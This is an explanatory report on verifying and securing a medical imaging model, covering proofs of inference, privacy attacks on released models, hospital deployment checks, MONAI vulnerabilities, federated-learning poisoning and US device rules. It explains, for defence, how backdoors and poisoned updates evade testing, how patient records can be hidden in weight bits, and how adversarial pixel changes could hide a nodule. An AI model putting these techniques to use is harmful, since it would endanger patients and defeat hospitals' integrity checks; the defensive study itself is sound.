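The time grew by a factor of only 8.3 for a model 104 times as large. But the system is designed to prove how someone trained a model, and the times cover only the operations it includes, so they don't directly measure how long it would take to prove an everyday answer. In the models with one to two billion weights, softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions, took more than half the time.

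*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately and links the layers with hashes, so a provider can't combine layers from different runs. With enough machines, the total time is the time to run the model plus the time to prove its slowest layer. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that needs less computation but gives up some of these guarantees. The provider commits to all the intermediate results with a Merkle tree, then reveals the values along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the hospital's check takes about 12. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and reveals some of the weights. The hospital sees only part of the calculation, so a single check could miss a small deviation elsewhere, as could a check that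 samples blocks of a quantised file.

None of these proofs establishes that the committed model is the approved one, so the manufacturer has to publish or sign the commitment for release 4 so that the hospital can compare it with the provider's. The software that prepares the scan and draws the boxes needs its own check unless the proof covers it.

### The four approaches compared

| Approach | Who must be trusted | Cost | What escapes |
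|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation with a TEE | The chip maker, anyone with physical access, and whoever sets the expected values | Suitable hardware, some speed, and upkeep of the expected values | Interposer attacks and flaws in the processor |
| ECC and rehashing | The administrator of the machine | About 6% of GPU memory for ECC, and under a second per hash for a small model | Changes between hashes, and a falsified result |
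| Test questions | The source of the baseline, and the provider not to treat tests differently | From cents to a few dollars a year for frequent checks | Backdoors and very small changes |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Whoever vouches for the commitment | Seconds to minutes of computing per proof | Software outside the proof |

Zero-knowledge proofs are the only approach here that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty or the security of its hardware, but they are too slow to generate for every answer from a large model. A provider could instead commit to its model in advance and prove only disputed or randomly selected answers. A hospital that runs a small detector on its own server needs these proofs less, since it can inspect the machine and rehash the weights as often as it likes. Its main risk is that an administrator could falsify the checks, and attestation to an outside verifier makes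 that harder.

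## What can leak when a model leaves a protected environment?

A valid signature lets the hospital rule out changes made to the model after signing, but it doesn't show whether the weights contain information about the patients whose scans were used in training. The staff of the trusted research environment (TRE) have to determine this before they release the model, because they can't recall a file once someone outside has copied it.

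### Checks designed for tables and graphs

TREs generally follow the Five Safes scheme. Approved researchers work on approved projects in a controlled setting, the data contain no names or other direct identifiers, and staff check every output before release. Researchers usually have no internet access inside the TRE and can't copy text out of it, so preventing leaks depends heavily on the output check.

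Someone checking a table looks for small counts. If a table of lung cancer cases by age and postcode has a cell containing a single 93-year-old, a neighbour might recognise that person, so the checker asks the researcher to merge or remove the cell. Similar rules apply to simple statistical models. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) explains that trusted research environments (TREs) typically want a regression model to have at least ten more records than fitted parameters. An image network with ten million weights would need more than ten million scans to meet this rule.

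*Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) reports that a saved model can contain the network's design, its weights, the training settings and sometimes the names of variables in the data. Someone checking the file might notice a revealing variable name, but nobody can recognise a patient's data by reading millions of weights. The researchers interviewed 14 British and six international TREs, and none had a mature process for checking models. A later paper on operational risks, *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, still calls such checks "very much a specialist activity".

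### How patient data can travel inside a model

In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. If every patient in the training set attended a cancer clinic, for example, membership reveals a diagnosis. The attack can work because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on.

In *attribute inference*, an attacker uses the model to infer a missing detail about a person. Suppose a model predicts readmission from age, sex, smoking and HIV status, and the attacker knows everything about a patient, including whether they were readmitted, except their HIV status. The attacker runs the model with both possible values and picks the one for which it assigns a higher probability to the patient's actual outcome.

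A model can also memorise individual records, usually because it has too many parameters for the number of patients. An attacker may then be able to reconstruct some of the training data. A language model trained on clinic letters might repeat part of a letter.

Some models store patient records by design. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so its file has to include that data. Support vector machines, another common type, keep some of their training cases. Anyone who opens such a file can read the stored values without a special attack.

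Finally, a dishonest researcher can hide data in the weights. A 32-bit weight has 23 bits for its fractional part, and overwriting the last eight changes the weight by less than 0.004%, which would hardly affect the model's answers. Ten million weights can hold ten megabytes this way, enough for 10,000 patient records of one kilobyte each. If the researcher encrypts the records first, they look random, much like the last bits of ordinary weights. Converting the weights to a 16-bit format would erase this hidden data, but not data that the researcher had trained the model to reproduce.

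Because of these risks, Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023) warn in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* that a trained model may itself count as personal data under data protection law. They also find it unclear who is responsible if patient data leak after the model's release.

### A membership attack in numbers

The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) is one of the strongest membership attacks, and researchers often use it to test models. The attacker trains many models of the same kind as the target, some with a person's record and some without it, then measures each model's error on that record and checks which group the target's error resembles. The attacker needs only the target's answers, not its weights.

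Suppose the lung-nodule detector learned from 1,000 patients, and an attacker tests it on their scans and those of 1,000 other people. The attack gives each person a score, and the attacker flags everyone above a threshold as a member. The *true positive rate* is the share of members flagged, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members flagged. In this invented example, the results depend heavily on the threshold:

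| Measure | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (true positive rate) | 520 (52%) | 10 (1%) |
| Non-members flagged (false positive rate) | 480 (48%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Correct answers for all 2,000 people | 52% | 50.45% |
| Flagged people who really were members | 52% | 91% |

Both versions are barely better than chance in overall accuracy, and the strict one scores lower. But when the strict version flags someone, it is right ten times out of eleven. The ten patients it exposes might be those with unusual scans, which the detector partly memorised. A TRE that checked only overall accuracy would approve the model and miss the risk to these patients.

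In *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) criticise the use of averages in research on privacy attacks, because a single disclosure is enough to harm a patient. Someone checking a table looks at every cell for the same reason.

A small number of hits could also be luck, but that is unlikely in this example because eleven random guesses would include at least ten members only about 0.6% of the time. The share of flagged people who are members also depends on how far the attacker can already narrow down the candidates. If the 1,000 patients were hidden among 100,000 other people instead of 1,000, the same false positive rate would produce 100 false alarms, and only 9% of the people flagged would be members.

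### GRAIMATTER, SACRO-ML and RELEASE-AI

GRAIMATTER, a British research project, produced the first detailed advice on releasing models from TREs. It appeared in 2022 as *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* from DARE UK, a programme for research with sensitive data. It recommends that researchers and TRE staff discuss the risks before any training, and that the staff set aside some data that the researchers never see. The staff should later use this data to test the finished model.

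The recommendations distinguish controls that reduce the personal data in a model from controls that limit how people can query it after release. Models that store or may memorise records need extra protection, such as training on grouped data. If the release depends on query limits, an outside party should test them and a contract should state who maintains them.

The project did not consider models that researchers adapt from a pretrained one, which is a significant gap because many medical models now start that way. DARE UK did not expect any TRE to adopt the whole list of measures, because some might prove unnecessary in practice.

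SACRO-ML, the free software that Smith and colleagues describe, puts part of this advice into practice. One half of it warns researchers about risky settings during training, such as letting a decision tree create a group with only one patient, which a widely used library does by default. The TRE defines the acceptable limits in a file that researchers can't edit. The software also detects when someone changes a setting without retraining the model.

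The other half attacks the finished model. It includes LiRA and a harsher test in which the attacker learns from the model's answers for patients in its training data and for other patients. A real attacker wouldn't normally have that information, but the test gives staff some idea of how well future attacks might work.

For attribute inference, the software compares how often it correctly guesses a missing value for patients in the training data and for other patients. If it succeeds for 30% of the training patients and 20% of the others, the ratio is 1.5, and a ratio above 1 suggests a leak. If both figures were 30%, the model would have learned a general pattern, such as a link between smoking and lung disease, rather than private information about any one patient.

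*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the advice to a project's whole life, with a framework of 28 statements in six phases from design to release. Each statement gives the role responsible for a measure and whether that person must, should or could take it. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A model of a rare genetic disease that anyone can download would presumably need stricter checks than a bed-occupancy forecast used inside one hospital.

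A companion guide, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by the type of output they produce, so staff don't need to know every algorithm. For models that store patient records, it suggests either anonymising the training data or keeping the model behind a system that lets only trusted users query it.

### What tree-based models reveal

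Running LiRA on every candidate model takes a lot of computation, so Preen and Smith looked for warning signs that need less. They studied decision trees, as well as random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many trees. A decision tree sorts patients into groups with a series of questions. Its final groups resemble the cells of a table, so the rule against small counts applies directly.

The researchers tested about 73,600 combinations of settings, methods and datasets, using six sets of tabular data. Settings that were risky on one dataset tended to be risky on the others, especially deep trees and small final groups. The researchers used one dataset, of intensive-care patients, to derive simple rules for predicting which settings would be among the riskiest 20%. The rules were right 89% to 97% of the time on the other five datasets, whereas always answering "low risk" would be right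 80% of the time. A more useful measure is the share of risky combinations the rules caught, which was 78% to 98%.

Avoiding the risky settings usually cost little accuracy. In the random forests for one dataset, it lowered the best score on the medical task by only 0.005, while the attack's score fell by 0.13. (Both are AUC scores, so 0.5 means guessing.)

Preen and Smith also examined the finished trees for warning signs such as small groups. Models with all the signs were almost always vulnerable to LiRA by their raw measures, but many with none were vulnerable too. TRE staff can therefore use the check to justify rejecting a model, but not releasing one.

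The results also depend on how one measures success. At a false positive rate of 0.01, only 451 of the combinations did clearly better than chance, and at 0.001 only 97 did. Among these, models with warning signs did no worse than the rest. But the difference between the people about whom the attack was most and least confident was nearly always too large to be due to chance. The study doesn't cover image networks, so the lung-nodule detector would still need its own attack tests.

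### What privacy protection costs

Researchers can also limit the risk mathematically with *differential privacy*, which usually means adding random noise during training. Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ in one patient's record. A training method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

With ε = 0.1, including or leaving out one patient changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. The guarantee is weaker for groups, and for ten patients with the same rare condition, the maximum factor rises to *e*¹, or about 2.7.

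Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues, in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, compared three models with and without this protection. The table shows how well each did its task (the F1 score) and how well a membership attack worked:

| Model | Task score, before and after | Attack score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.92, 0.60 | 0.85, 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.89, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.74 |
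| Neural network | 0.80, 0.735 | 0.52, 0.49 |

Differential privacy protected the support vector machine but made it far less useful. It reduced the random forest's accuracy and added almost no privacy. The neural network hardly needed protection, if an attack score of 0.5 means the attack did no better than guessing, as it usually does. A trusted research environment (TRE) therefore can't assume that a model is both private and useful just because its developer used differential privacy.

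### Releasing the files or answering queries

Hotchkiss and colleagues recommend avoiding release where possible. A TRE can host the finished model and let approved users send it new cases through a web page or another program. Outsiders then see only the answers, and the TRE can limit how many queries each user makes.

Hosting the model doesn't remove the risk, because LiRA can work from the model's answers alone. It does prevent anyone from reading stored records or hidden data directly from the file, and the TRE can withdraw access if it discovers a problem. Returning only the boxes, without their scores, would give an attacker less information, though radiologists may want the scores.

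This arrangement requires a hospital to send every scan to the TRE, and the detector stops working whenever the service or connection fails. The hospital also has to rely on attestation or test questions to know that the TRE is still running the approved version.

TREs differ in what they allow. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from long-running population studies, lets them bring models in but doesn't allow any model to leave "under any circumstances". The reason given in its policy, last modified in December 2025, is that participants' data could be embedded in the weights. Under this rule, the research team couldn't hand the lung-nodule detector to a manufacturer. The policy is open to review in line with the work of the AI Risk Evaluation Community Group, for which Hotchkiss and colleagues wrote their report, but DARE UK's *Community directory* now lists that group as archived.

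The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee lets models leave after a risk assessment. HIC staff attack the model with full access to its parameters, as the centre's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* explains. This is a sensible standard, since anyone who receives the files will have the same access. UK LLC's ban gives patients more certainty, but it keeps useful models out of hospitals.

### Stolen weights and the limits of encryption

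If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the effect is the same as an unapproved release. The thief can query the copy without limit and search it for patient data. The original stays unchanged, so the owner may never notice.

The developer also loses much of its investment. Training the detector took computing time and the work of radiologists who marked nodules on thousands of scans, but a competitor with the files needs only a computer to run it. The developer can't revoke stolen weights as it could a stolen password.

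The weights also make it easier to design misleading inputs. A simple model might multiply each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight and add up the results. If the weights average 0.1 in size, an attacker who knows them can change every pixel by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the total. No one would see the difference, but the total would fall by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1, which could be enough to hide a nodule.

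A neural network is more complicated, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate the effect of all the pixels at once. Someone who can only query the model might have to test the pixels one by one, which takes about 10,000 queries and could exceed the TRE's query limit. Keeping the weights secret is only a partial defence, because an image designed to fool one model sometimes fools a similar one. The attacker also has to get the altered scan into the hospital's system.

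Encryption protects the weights while they are stored or in transit. Someone who steals a backup disk gets nothing useful unless the key is on it too. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, which normally leaves them readable in its memory. An administrator who can read that memory or obtain the key can copy them. Trusted hardware can keep the weights encrypted in memory, but researchers have demonstrated attacks against it.

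Encryption does not replace a signature. Some encryption methods detect changes to the encrypted file, but anyone with the key can encrypt a different model that will pass this check, so the hospital still has to verify the manufacturer's signature after decryption. Encryption also does not affect what a model reveals through its answers.

### Tying the approval to one file

A dishonest researcher could give staff of a trusted research environment (TRE) a clean model to test, then export a different one with patient records hidden in its weights. The TRE can prevent this by hashing the file it tests and releasing only a file with the same hash.

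DARE UK recommends keeping a snapshot of the software that produced the approved model, so that auditors can reproduce it. The snapshot doesn't replace the hash, because retraining on another machine may give slightly different weights even if nobody has tampered with anything. DARE UK also wants the public registers of data use to list trained models and the details of their release. The registers could include the hash too, so that a manufacturer or hospital could check that a file is the model the TRE approved.

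The order of the steps matters, because many privacy measures change the weights:

1. The researchers finish training, including any differential privacy, and remove stored records. They also round the weights if the TRE requires it.
2. TRE staff run the simulated attacks on the resulting file.
3. The researchers test the accuracy of that same file.
4. The TRE records the file's hash in the approval, and the research team signs the file.
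5. The TRE releases the file after checking that its hash still matches.

If the researchers added the privacy protection after the accuracy test, the test result would not apply to the protected model. For the support vector machine in the comparison by Hotchkiss and colleagues, the researchers would report a score of 0.92 when the protected model scored 0.60.

When the manufacturer converts the approved weights to another format, the new file can't contain more information about the patients unless the manufacturer uses other data about them. A new privacy check may therefore be unnecessary, although the TRE's contract might require one. The manufacturer still has to test and sign the converted file, with a record that links it to the hash the TRE approved.

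## How can a hospital check a model it receives and keep it unchanged?

What a hospital can check depends on where the model runs, because the location determines who controls the files. Medical models commonly run in one of three places:

| Where the model runs | Who controls the files | What the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's cloud service | The manufacturer and the cloud company | The answers, and any attestation the manufacturer offers |
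| A server in the hospital | The hospital's IT staff, and suppliers with maintenance accounts | Every file, each time the model starts |
| A scanner or other device | The device's manufacturer and its technicians | Usually only the answers and the version number on the screen |

With a cloud service, the hospital can send test scans and insist on notice before the manufacturer changes the model. On a scanner, staff usually can't install their own checking program, so they depend on the device to verify updates before installing them. A hospital server, like the one that runs the lung-nodule detector, gives staff the most control but also requires the most work from them.

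### The route of a scan

A chest scan typically passes through several systems before it affects a patient's care:

1. The CT scanner sends the images to the image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system). It uses DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol for medical images.
2. The archive, or a routing program beside it, sends a copy to the detector's server.
3. Software on the server resamples the images and runs the model on them.
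4. The software saves the boxes and scores as a new DICOM file and sends it to the archive.
5. The radiologist views the scan and the boxes on a workstation and dictates a report.
6. The report goes into the patient's record, where the treating doctor reads it.

Someone who can write to the archive could alter a scan before the detector receives it or delete a box afterwards, and the model would still pass every check. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, cite studies from 2015 to 2020 that each found hundreds of archives accessible from the internet, a number that grew over time. They also warn that hospitals often keep the data of several systems on common storage, where one infected system with unlimited write access can damage the rest. The detector's files should therefore be on separate storage.

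Some standard defences are only partly suited to this route. A data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, can't be used with DICOM, which needs two-way communication. Eichelberg and colleagues say allow-listing, which blocks every program not on an approved list, should be fairly simple on imaging workstations because they run few applications. But it wouldn't stop an approved detector from loading a replaced weights file, because weights aren't a program.

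### Outdated systems and attacks on hospitals

Many hospitals run software that no longer receives security updates. Oliver Wyman's *Your Hospital's Tech Debt Is A Silent Patient Safety Crisis* cites a 2023 US health department report in which 96% of hospitals said they had end-of-life operating systems or software with known vulnerabilities. A single computer running such software is enough to put a hospital in that group, so the figure doesn't show how much hospital equipment is at risk.

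In 2026, RunSafe, a security company with a commercial interest in the results, surveyed healthcare organisations about medical devices. HIPAA Journal reports that 28% of respondents had devices past the end of support and that 44% had such devices with known, unpatched flaws. The second group is part of the first, so the two figures can't both be shares of all respondents. According to TechTarget, nearly a quarter of respondents had experienced an attack, and 80% of these reported a moderate or significant effect on patient care.

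ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, analysed publicly reported cyber incidents in the health sector from January 2021 to March 2023 and found that 54% involved ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. Healthcare providers, especially hospitals, were the most affected. Health-ISAC, an association for sharing security information among health organisations, counted 455 ransomware incidents worldwide in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *Healthcare Under Siege* (2026). CyberMaterial reports that ENISA's 2026 assessment still places health among the sectors whose defences lag behind their importance.

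Ransomware can also reach clinical equipment. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected 1,200 diagnostic devices and disrupted 81 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, according to the trade magazine 24x7. An intruder who can encrypt a model's files can usually overwrite them too. A hospital would learn of ransomware from the ransom demand, but it might not notice an altered model that kept producing plausible boxes.

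Attackers can also get in through connections to suppliers. Battelle's *The Long Shadow of Old Tech* describes a widely used patient monitor whose firmware had a hidden backdoor and had been attempting to connect to an overseas server for more than ten years. A firewall that allows only listed connections would block such traffic. The hospital can also keep the supplier's maintenance account switched off until a technician needs it, and recheck the model's files after each session.

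None of these reports describes an attacker changing the weights of a model in clinical use, and there appears to be no publicly documented case, but a hospital that never compares hashes could easily miss such a change. The evidence that hospitals need backups and security updates is much stronger, so model checks should not take money from those.

### Vulnerabilities in MONAI

A malicious model package can attack the hospital's server through flaws in the software that opens it. MONAI, the medical imaging framework whose package format the lung-nodule example follows, had several such flaws:

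| Advisory | What a malicious file could do | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-58756 | A checkpoint could run code when someone loaded it | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2025-58755 | A zipped package could write files outside its own folder | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2025-58757 | Specially named entries in a dataset could run code | 1.5.1 |
| CVE-2026-21851 | A package from a private NVIDIA catalogue could write files outside its folder | 1.5.2 |
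| GHSA-qxq5-qhx6-94qw | A saved algorithm or array file could run code | 1.6.0 |

GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), a copy of MONAI's advisory, explains that one part of MONAI restricted PyTorch to loading only weights, but other parts did not. Users who downloaded a pretrained model to save training time could therefore run an attacker's code. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), a public vulnerability record, listed no fixed version at publication on 8 September 2025. MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.1* later announced fixes for all three of that year's advisories.

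An attacker could use the zip flaw to overwrite system files or install programs that start with the computer. In a test described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-58755* (2025), MONAI downloaded a malicious package, skipped the hash check because nobody had supplied an expected hash, and wrote a file to the server's top-level folder. The fix missed one download function. GitLab's *CVE-2026-21851* (2026) calls this an apparent oversight, since similar functions already unpacked files safely.

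An OMS signature covers the files in a folder, so staff have to unpack a zipped package before they can verify it, and an attack using the flaw happens during unpacking. The manufacturer could also sign the zip file itself, or staff could unpack it on an isolated machine.

An earlier advisory stated that MONAI 1.5.2 had repaired a function that opened pickle files, but it had not. Kodem's *Incomplete Fix in MONAI* reports that nobody had changed the relevant file since July 2024, 18 months before that release. SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)* says the advisory had mistakenly pointed to the zip fix, and MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.2* lists only one security fix. A hospital that installed 1.5.2 and relied on the advisory would have wrongly thought it was safe.

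Version 1.6.0 saves these algorithms in JSON, a plain data format, and disables pickle loading by default for them and for NumPy array files, according to MONAI's *What’s new in 1.6.0*. Hospitals may not be able to update MONAI inside a commercial product, so they should ask the manufacturer which version it contains.

### A procedure for receiving the detector

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, advises organisations not to run a new model in their main environment right away. Staff should first inspect it in a separate, secure zone. For release 4 of the lung-nodule detector, the hospital could combine this advice with a signature check:

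| Step | Who does it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the signer's public key separately | IT security, from the manufacturer | Accept no packages yet |
| 2. Verify the package offline | IT security | Isolate the package and call the manufacturer |
| 3. Install a read-only copy on a test server | Two administrators | Keep using the current release |
| 4. Test that copy on local cases | Radiologists and a medical physicist | Keep using the current release |
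| 5. Record the version with each result | The detector's software, which the manufacturer sets up | Hold back the result and alert IT |
| 6. Recheck the files at every start | The loading software | Don't start the model |
| 7. Keep a verified earlier version | IT staff | Plan to work without the detector |

If hospital staff download the manufacturer's public key instead of receiving it with the contract, they can check the key by phoning the manufacturer and comparing its hash. They should take the phone number from the contract, because an attacker who controls the download page can change the number shown there.

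**Offline verification.** Staff download the package and its signature on an ordinary computer, then carry them to a machine with no network connection. The check needs only the verification program, the public key and the expected signer's name, which are already on that machine. For a Sigstore signature, staff must also install Sigstore's own keys beforehand.

Someone also has to check that same day whether the manufacturer has revoked the key or withdrawn the release, and bring the current revocation list to the machine. Memory sticks can carry malware, and security guidance often recommends disabling USB ports, so the hospital could disable all of them except one on this machine. The agencies also recommend scanning new models for malicious code.

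The detector runs from a read-only copy, under an account that can read the files but not change them. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends letting only a few privileged users access the weights and requiring two people for any change. It also recommends running models in a hardened container or virtual machine, which restricts what malicious code can reach. An administrator with full rights could remove the read-only setting and alter a file, but the start-up check would detect the change unless the administrator had also altered the check.

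If the model needs correcting for local scanners, the hospital has to make the correction and add its own signature to the corrected package before the tests. After the tests, staff move the same copy to the clinical server and compare its hashes again.

Each result should include a version record with the hash of the manifest and the versions of the surrounding software. Suppose staff discover on 10 June that someone changed the score threshold on 3 June. If the hospital scans 40 chests a day, the records identify about 280 scans for radiologists to read again. Without these records, staff might have to review every scan since the last successful check. The software must calculate the hash from the files it has loaded, because if it only copied a version number from the settings, a tampered detector would still record "release 4".

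At start-up, the loading software verifies the copy of the model in memory before running it. A server can run for months without restarting, so staff should also schedule a nightly check. The agencies recommend continuous scans for tampering.

The agencies advise organisations to be ready to return to the last known good state, and to keep hashes and encrypted copies of each release in a tamper-proof archive, with the hashes or encryption keys stored elsewhere. The hospital should save the whole virtual machine, because release 3 may not work with the libraries that release 4 needs.

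If release 3 is known to miss nodules near the chest wall, radiologists might do better without a detector for a day than by going back to it. The head of radiology should decide in advance whether to go back in such cases. Two people should have to approve any return to an older release, so that an attacker can't use the process to bring back a faulty version.

### What happens to patients if a check fails

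A failed check should stop the detector but not the scanner or the archive. Radiologists can still read the scans, though they may need more time and may miss some nodules that the detector would have marked. If the hospital uses the detector's scores to decide which scans to read first, it returns to the order of urgency that the referring doctors set.

The workstation has to display a clear message that the detector did not analyse the scan. Otherwise a radiologist might take the absence of boxes to mean that the detector found nothing. IT staff should keep the failed copy for investigation, and the head of radiology should decide whether anyone needs to reread scans from the days before the failure. A model that controls a device without a doctor involved would need a different fallback.

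### What 300 test cases can reveal

Hashes can't show whether the detector works on the hospital's own patients. Suppose radiologists test it on 300 randomly chosen local scans with known findings, and it makes no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The calculation assumes that the scans resemble future ones and that the known findings are correct.

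A low average error rate says little about a rare backdoor. If the trigger is present in one of every 10,000 scans, the probability that at least one of the 300 contains it is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%. The same formula gives these results for other faults:

| Scans that would reveal the fault | Chance that 300 scans include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
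| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| None, because the attacker adds the trigger later | 0% |

The hospital would need to test about 30,000 scans for a 95% chance of including the trigger, which appears in 1 in 10,000 scans. Even then, the radiologists might not recognise the problem, because if the detector normally misses one nodule in ten, a single extra miss looks like an ordinary mistake.

Small losses of accuracy are also hard to detect. If the detector normally finds 90% of nodules and the test scans contain 300 nodules, it should find about 270, but it could easily find ten more or fewer by chance. A loss of 1.4 percentage points, about what one backdoor caused in a photo classifier, would make it miss only about four more.

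Local testing is much better at finding faults that affect many scans, such as a wrong coordinate setting or score threshold. If the detector missed every nodule touching the chest wall, and one scan in 20 had such a nodule, the test would include about 15 of those scans.

The manufacturer can make the test more sensitive by supplying a signed file with a few sample scans and the exact boxes and scores that release 4 should produce for them. The hospital then compares outputs instead of counting errors. Rounding can cause tiny differences on other hardware, but a box that appears, disappears or moves needs an explanation. This comparison can reveal a wrong release or a faulty conversion with far fewer than 300 scans, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the sample scans.

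### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, hospitals train a shared model without sending their scans to one another. A server sends the model to each hospital, which trains it on its own scans and returns an *update*, which is either the new weights or the change in them. The server combines the updates into a new model and starts the next round.

When ten hospitals buy a finished model, there are ten transfers to protect. If they instead train one together for ten rounds, there are 200, because the server sends 100 copies and receives 100 updates. The approved weights also change every round, so nobody can check them against one fixed hash. The server can sign the model it sends in each round, and each hospital can sign its update. But a signature doesn't show that a hospital trained honestly, and an intruder in its systems could sign a harmful update.

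A few bad updates can have a large effect. Suppose eight honest hospitals want to raise a weight by 0.1, and two malicious ones reverse the change and multiply it by five, giving −0.5. The average is (8 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.5) / 10 = −0.02, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value, is still 0.1. Many defences therefore use the median or another method that limits the effect of extreme values, but these methods can also suppress a legitimate contribution from a hospital with unusual patients.

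Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, propose FedSecure-Chain. It looks for suspicious updates, combines the rest with a method that resists outliers, and records a hash of each update on a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to alter. They tested it in a simulation with ten clients standing in for hospitals and 569 breast cancer records, each made up of 30 measurements, not images.

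| Attack by 20% of clients | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Attack success, before and after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed labels | 82% | 92.8% | 48%, 12.0% |
| Manipulated updates | 75% | 91.3% | 65%, 18.2% |
| Backdoor | 84% | 93.1% | 42%, 15.4% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 94.2%, so the defence seems to recover most of the loss. However, the test set had only 86 cases, so each case changes accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The simulated backdoor was also easy to notice because it reduced ordinary accuracy by about ten points. Even with the defence, the backdoor still worked 15% of the time.

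At least some of Alruwaili and Moulahi's results appear not to be direct measurements. They write that the attack success rates "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and that they "adopt expected detection scores".

One of the detection rules also cannot flag two clients out of ten at once, whatever their scores. It measures how closely each update's direction matches the average, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite, and flags any score more than two standard deviations below the mean. Suppose eight honest clients score 1 and two malicious ones score −1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8, so the cut-off is −1, and neither malicious client falls below it. So it is hard to see how this rule alone could have caught 90% of the malicious clients in the reversed-label test, as the paper reports, if two of the ten were malicious in every round.

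The blockchain record can reveal that someone altered or removed an update after the client submitted it, but not whether the client was honest. A signed log kept by several hospitals might detect the same changes more simply. The paper concludes that this kind of collaborative AI is "ready for clinical deployment", but a simulation with 86 test cases doesn't support that, and the paper itself describes the dataset as a proof-of-concept benchmark.

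Hospitals that train a model together can still use the receiving procedure. They should exchange weights in a format that can't contain code, and they should not use intermediate versions on patients. When training ends, the coordinator signs one final package, and each hospital verifies and tests it as it would any other model it receives.

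## What do the rules for medical devices and AI require?

Medical device rules require manufacturers to protect a device's software, which in general terms includes a trained model. The main American, EU and British rules don't specifically require anyone to sign or hash model weights. They also define a manufacturer's duties much more clearly than those of a hospital that changes a model or installs one on its own.

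A law is binding. Guidance explains how a regulator thinks companies can comply, but they may choose another way. A standard is a technical document from a standards body, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

### Section 524B in the United States

The main binding rule is section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. It applies to anyone who asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, for permission to sell a "cyber device". A cyber device meets three conditions:

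- It includes software that the applicant validated, installed or authorised.
- It can connect to the internet.
- It has technical features, also validated, installed or authorised by the applicant, that could be vulnerable to cyber threats.

The applicant must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale. It must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must release patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle, and for critical ones as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components.

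These duties under section 524B took effect on 29 March 2023 and apply when a manufacturer makes a submission to FDA. The manufacturer of an older device therefore has to meet them only when it submits a change to that device.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance issued on 3 February, explains how to comply. It reads the second condition broadly: a USB port is enough, even if the manufacturer never intended the device to go online. The lung-nodule detector runs on a networked server, so it would almost certainly be a cyber device. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations are non-binding but advises companies to review their practices against them.

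### What FDA recommends on integrity

The guidance advises manufacturers to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay traffic. Its main recommendations on integrity would apply to the detector as follows:

| Subject | FDA's recommendation | What it would mean for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Verify that information comes from a trusted source and is unaltered | Check the manufacturer's signature, not only a hash |
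| Code | Verify software and configuration before running them | Check the package at every start |
| Data | Protect settings that affect safety | Prevent unauthorised changes to the score threshold |
| Running software | Monitor its integrity during use | Look for changes after the model has loaded |
| Updates | Accept only authenticated updates with a signed version number | Refuse an altered release 4 |
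| Older versions | Block them unless safety requires one, and log any exception | Refuse release 3, even with a valid signature |

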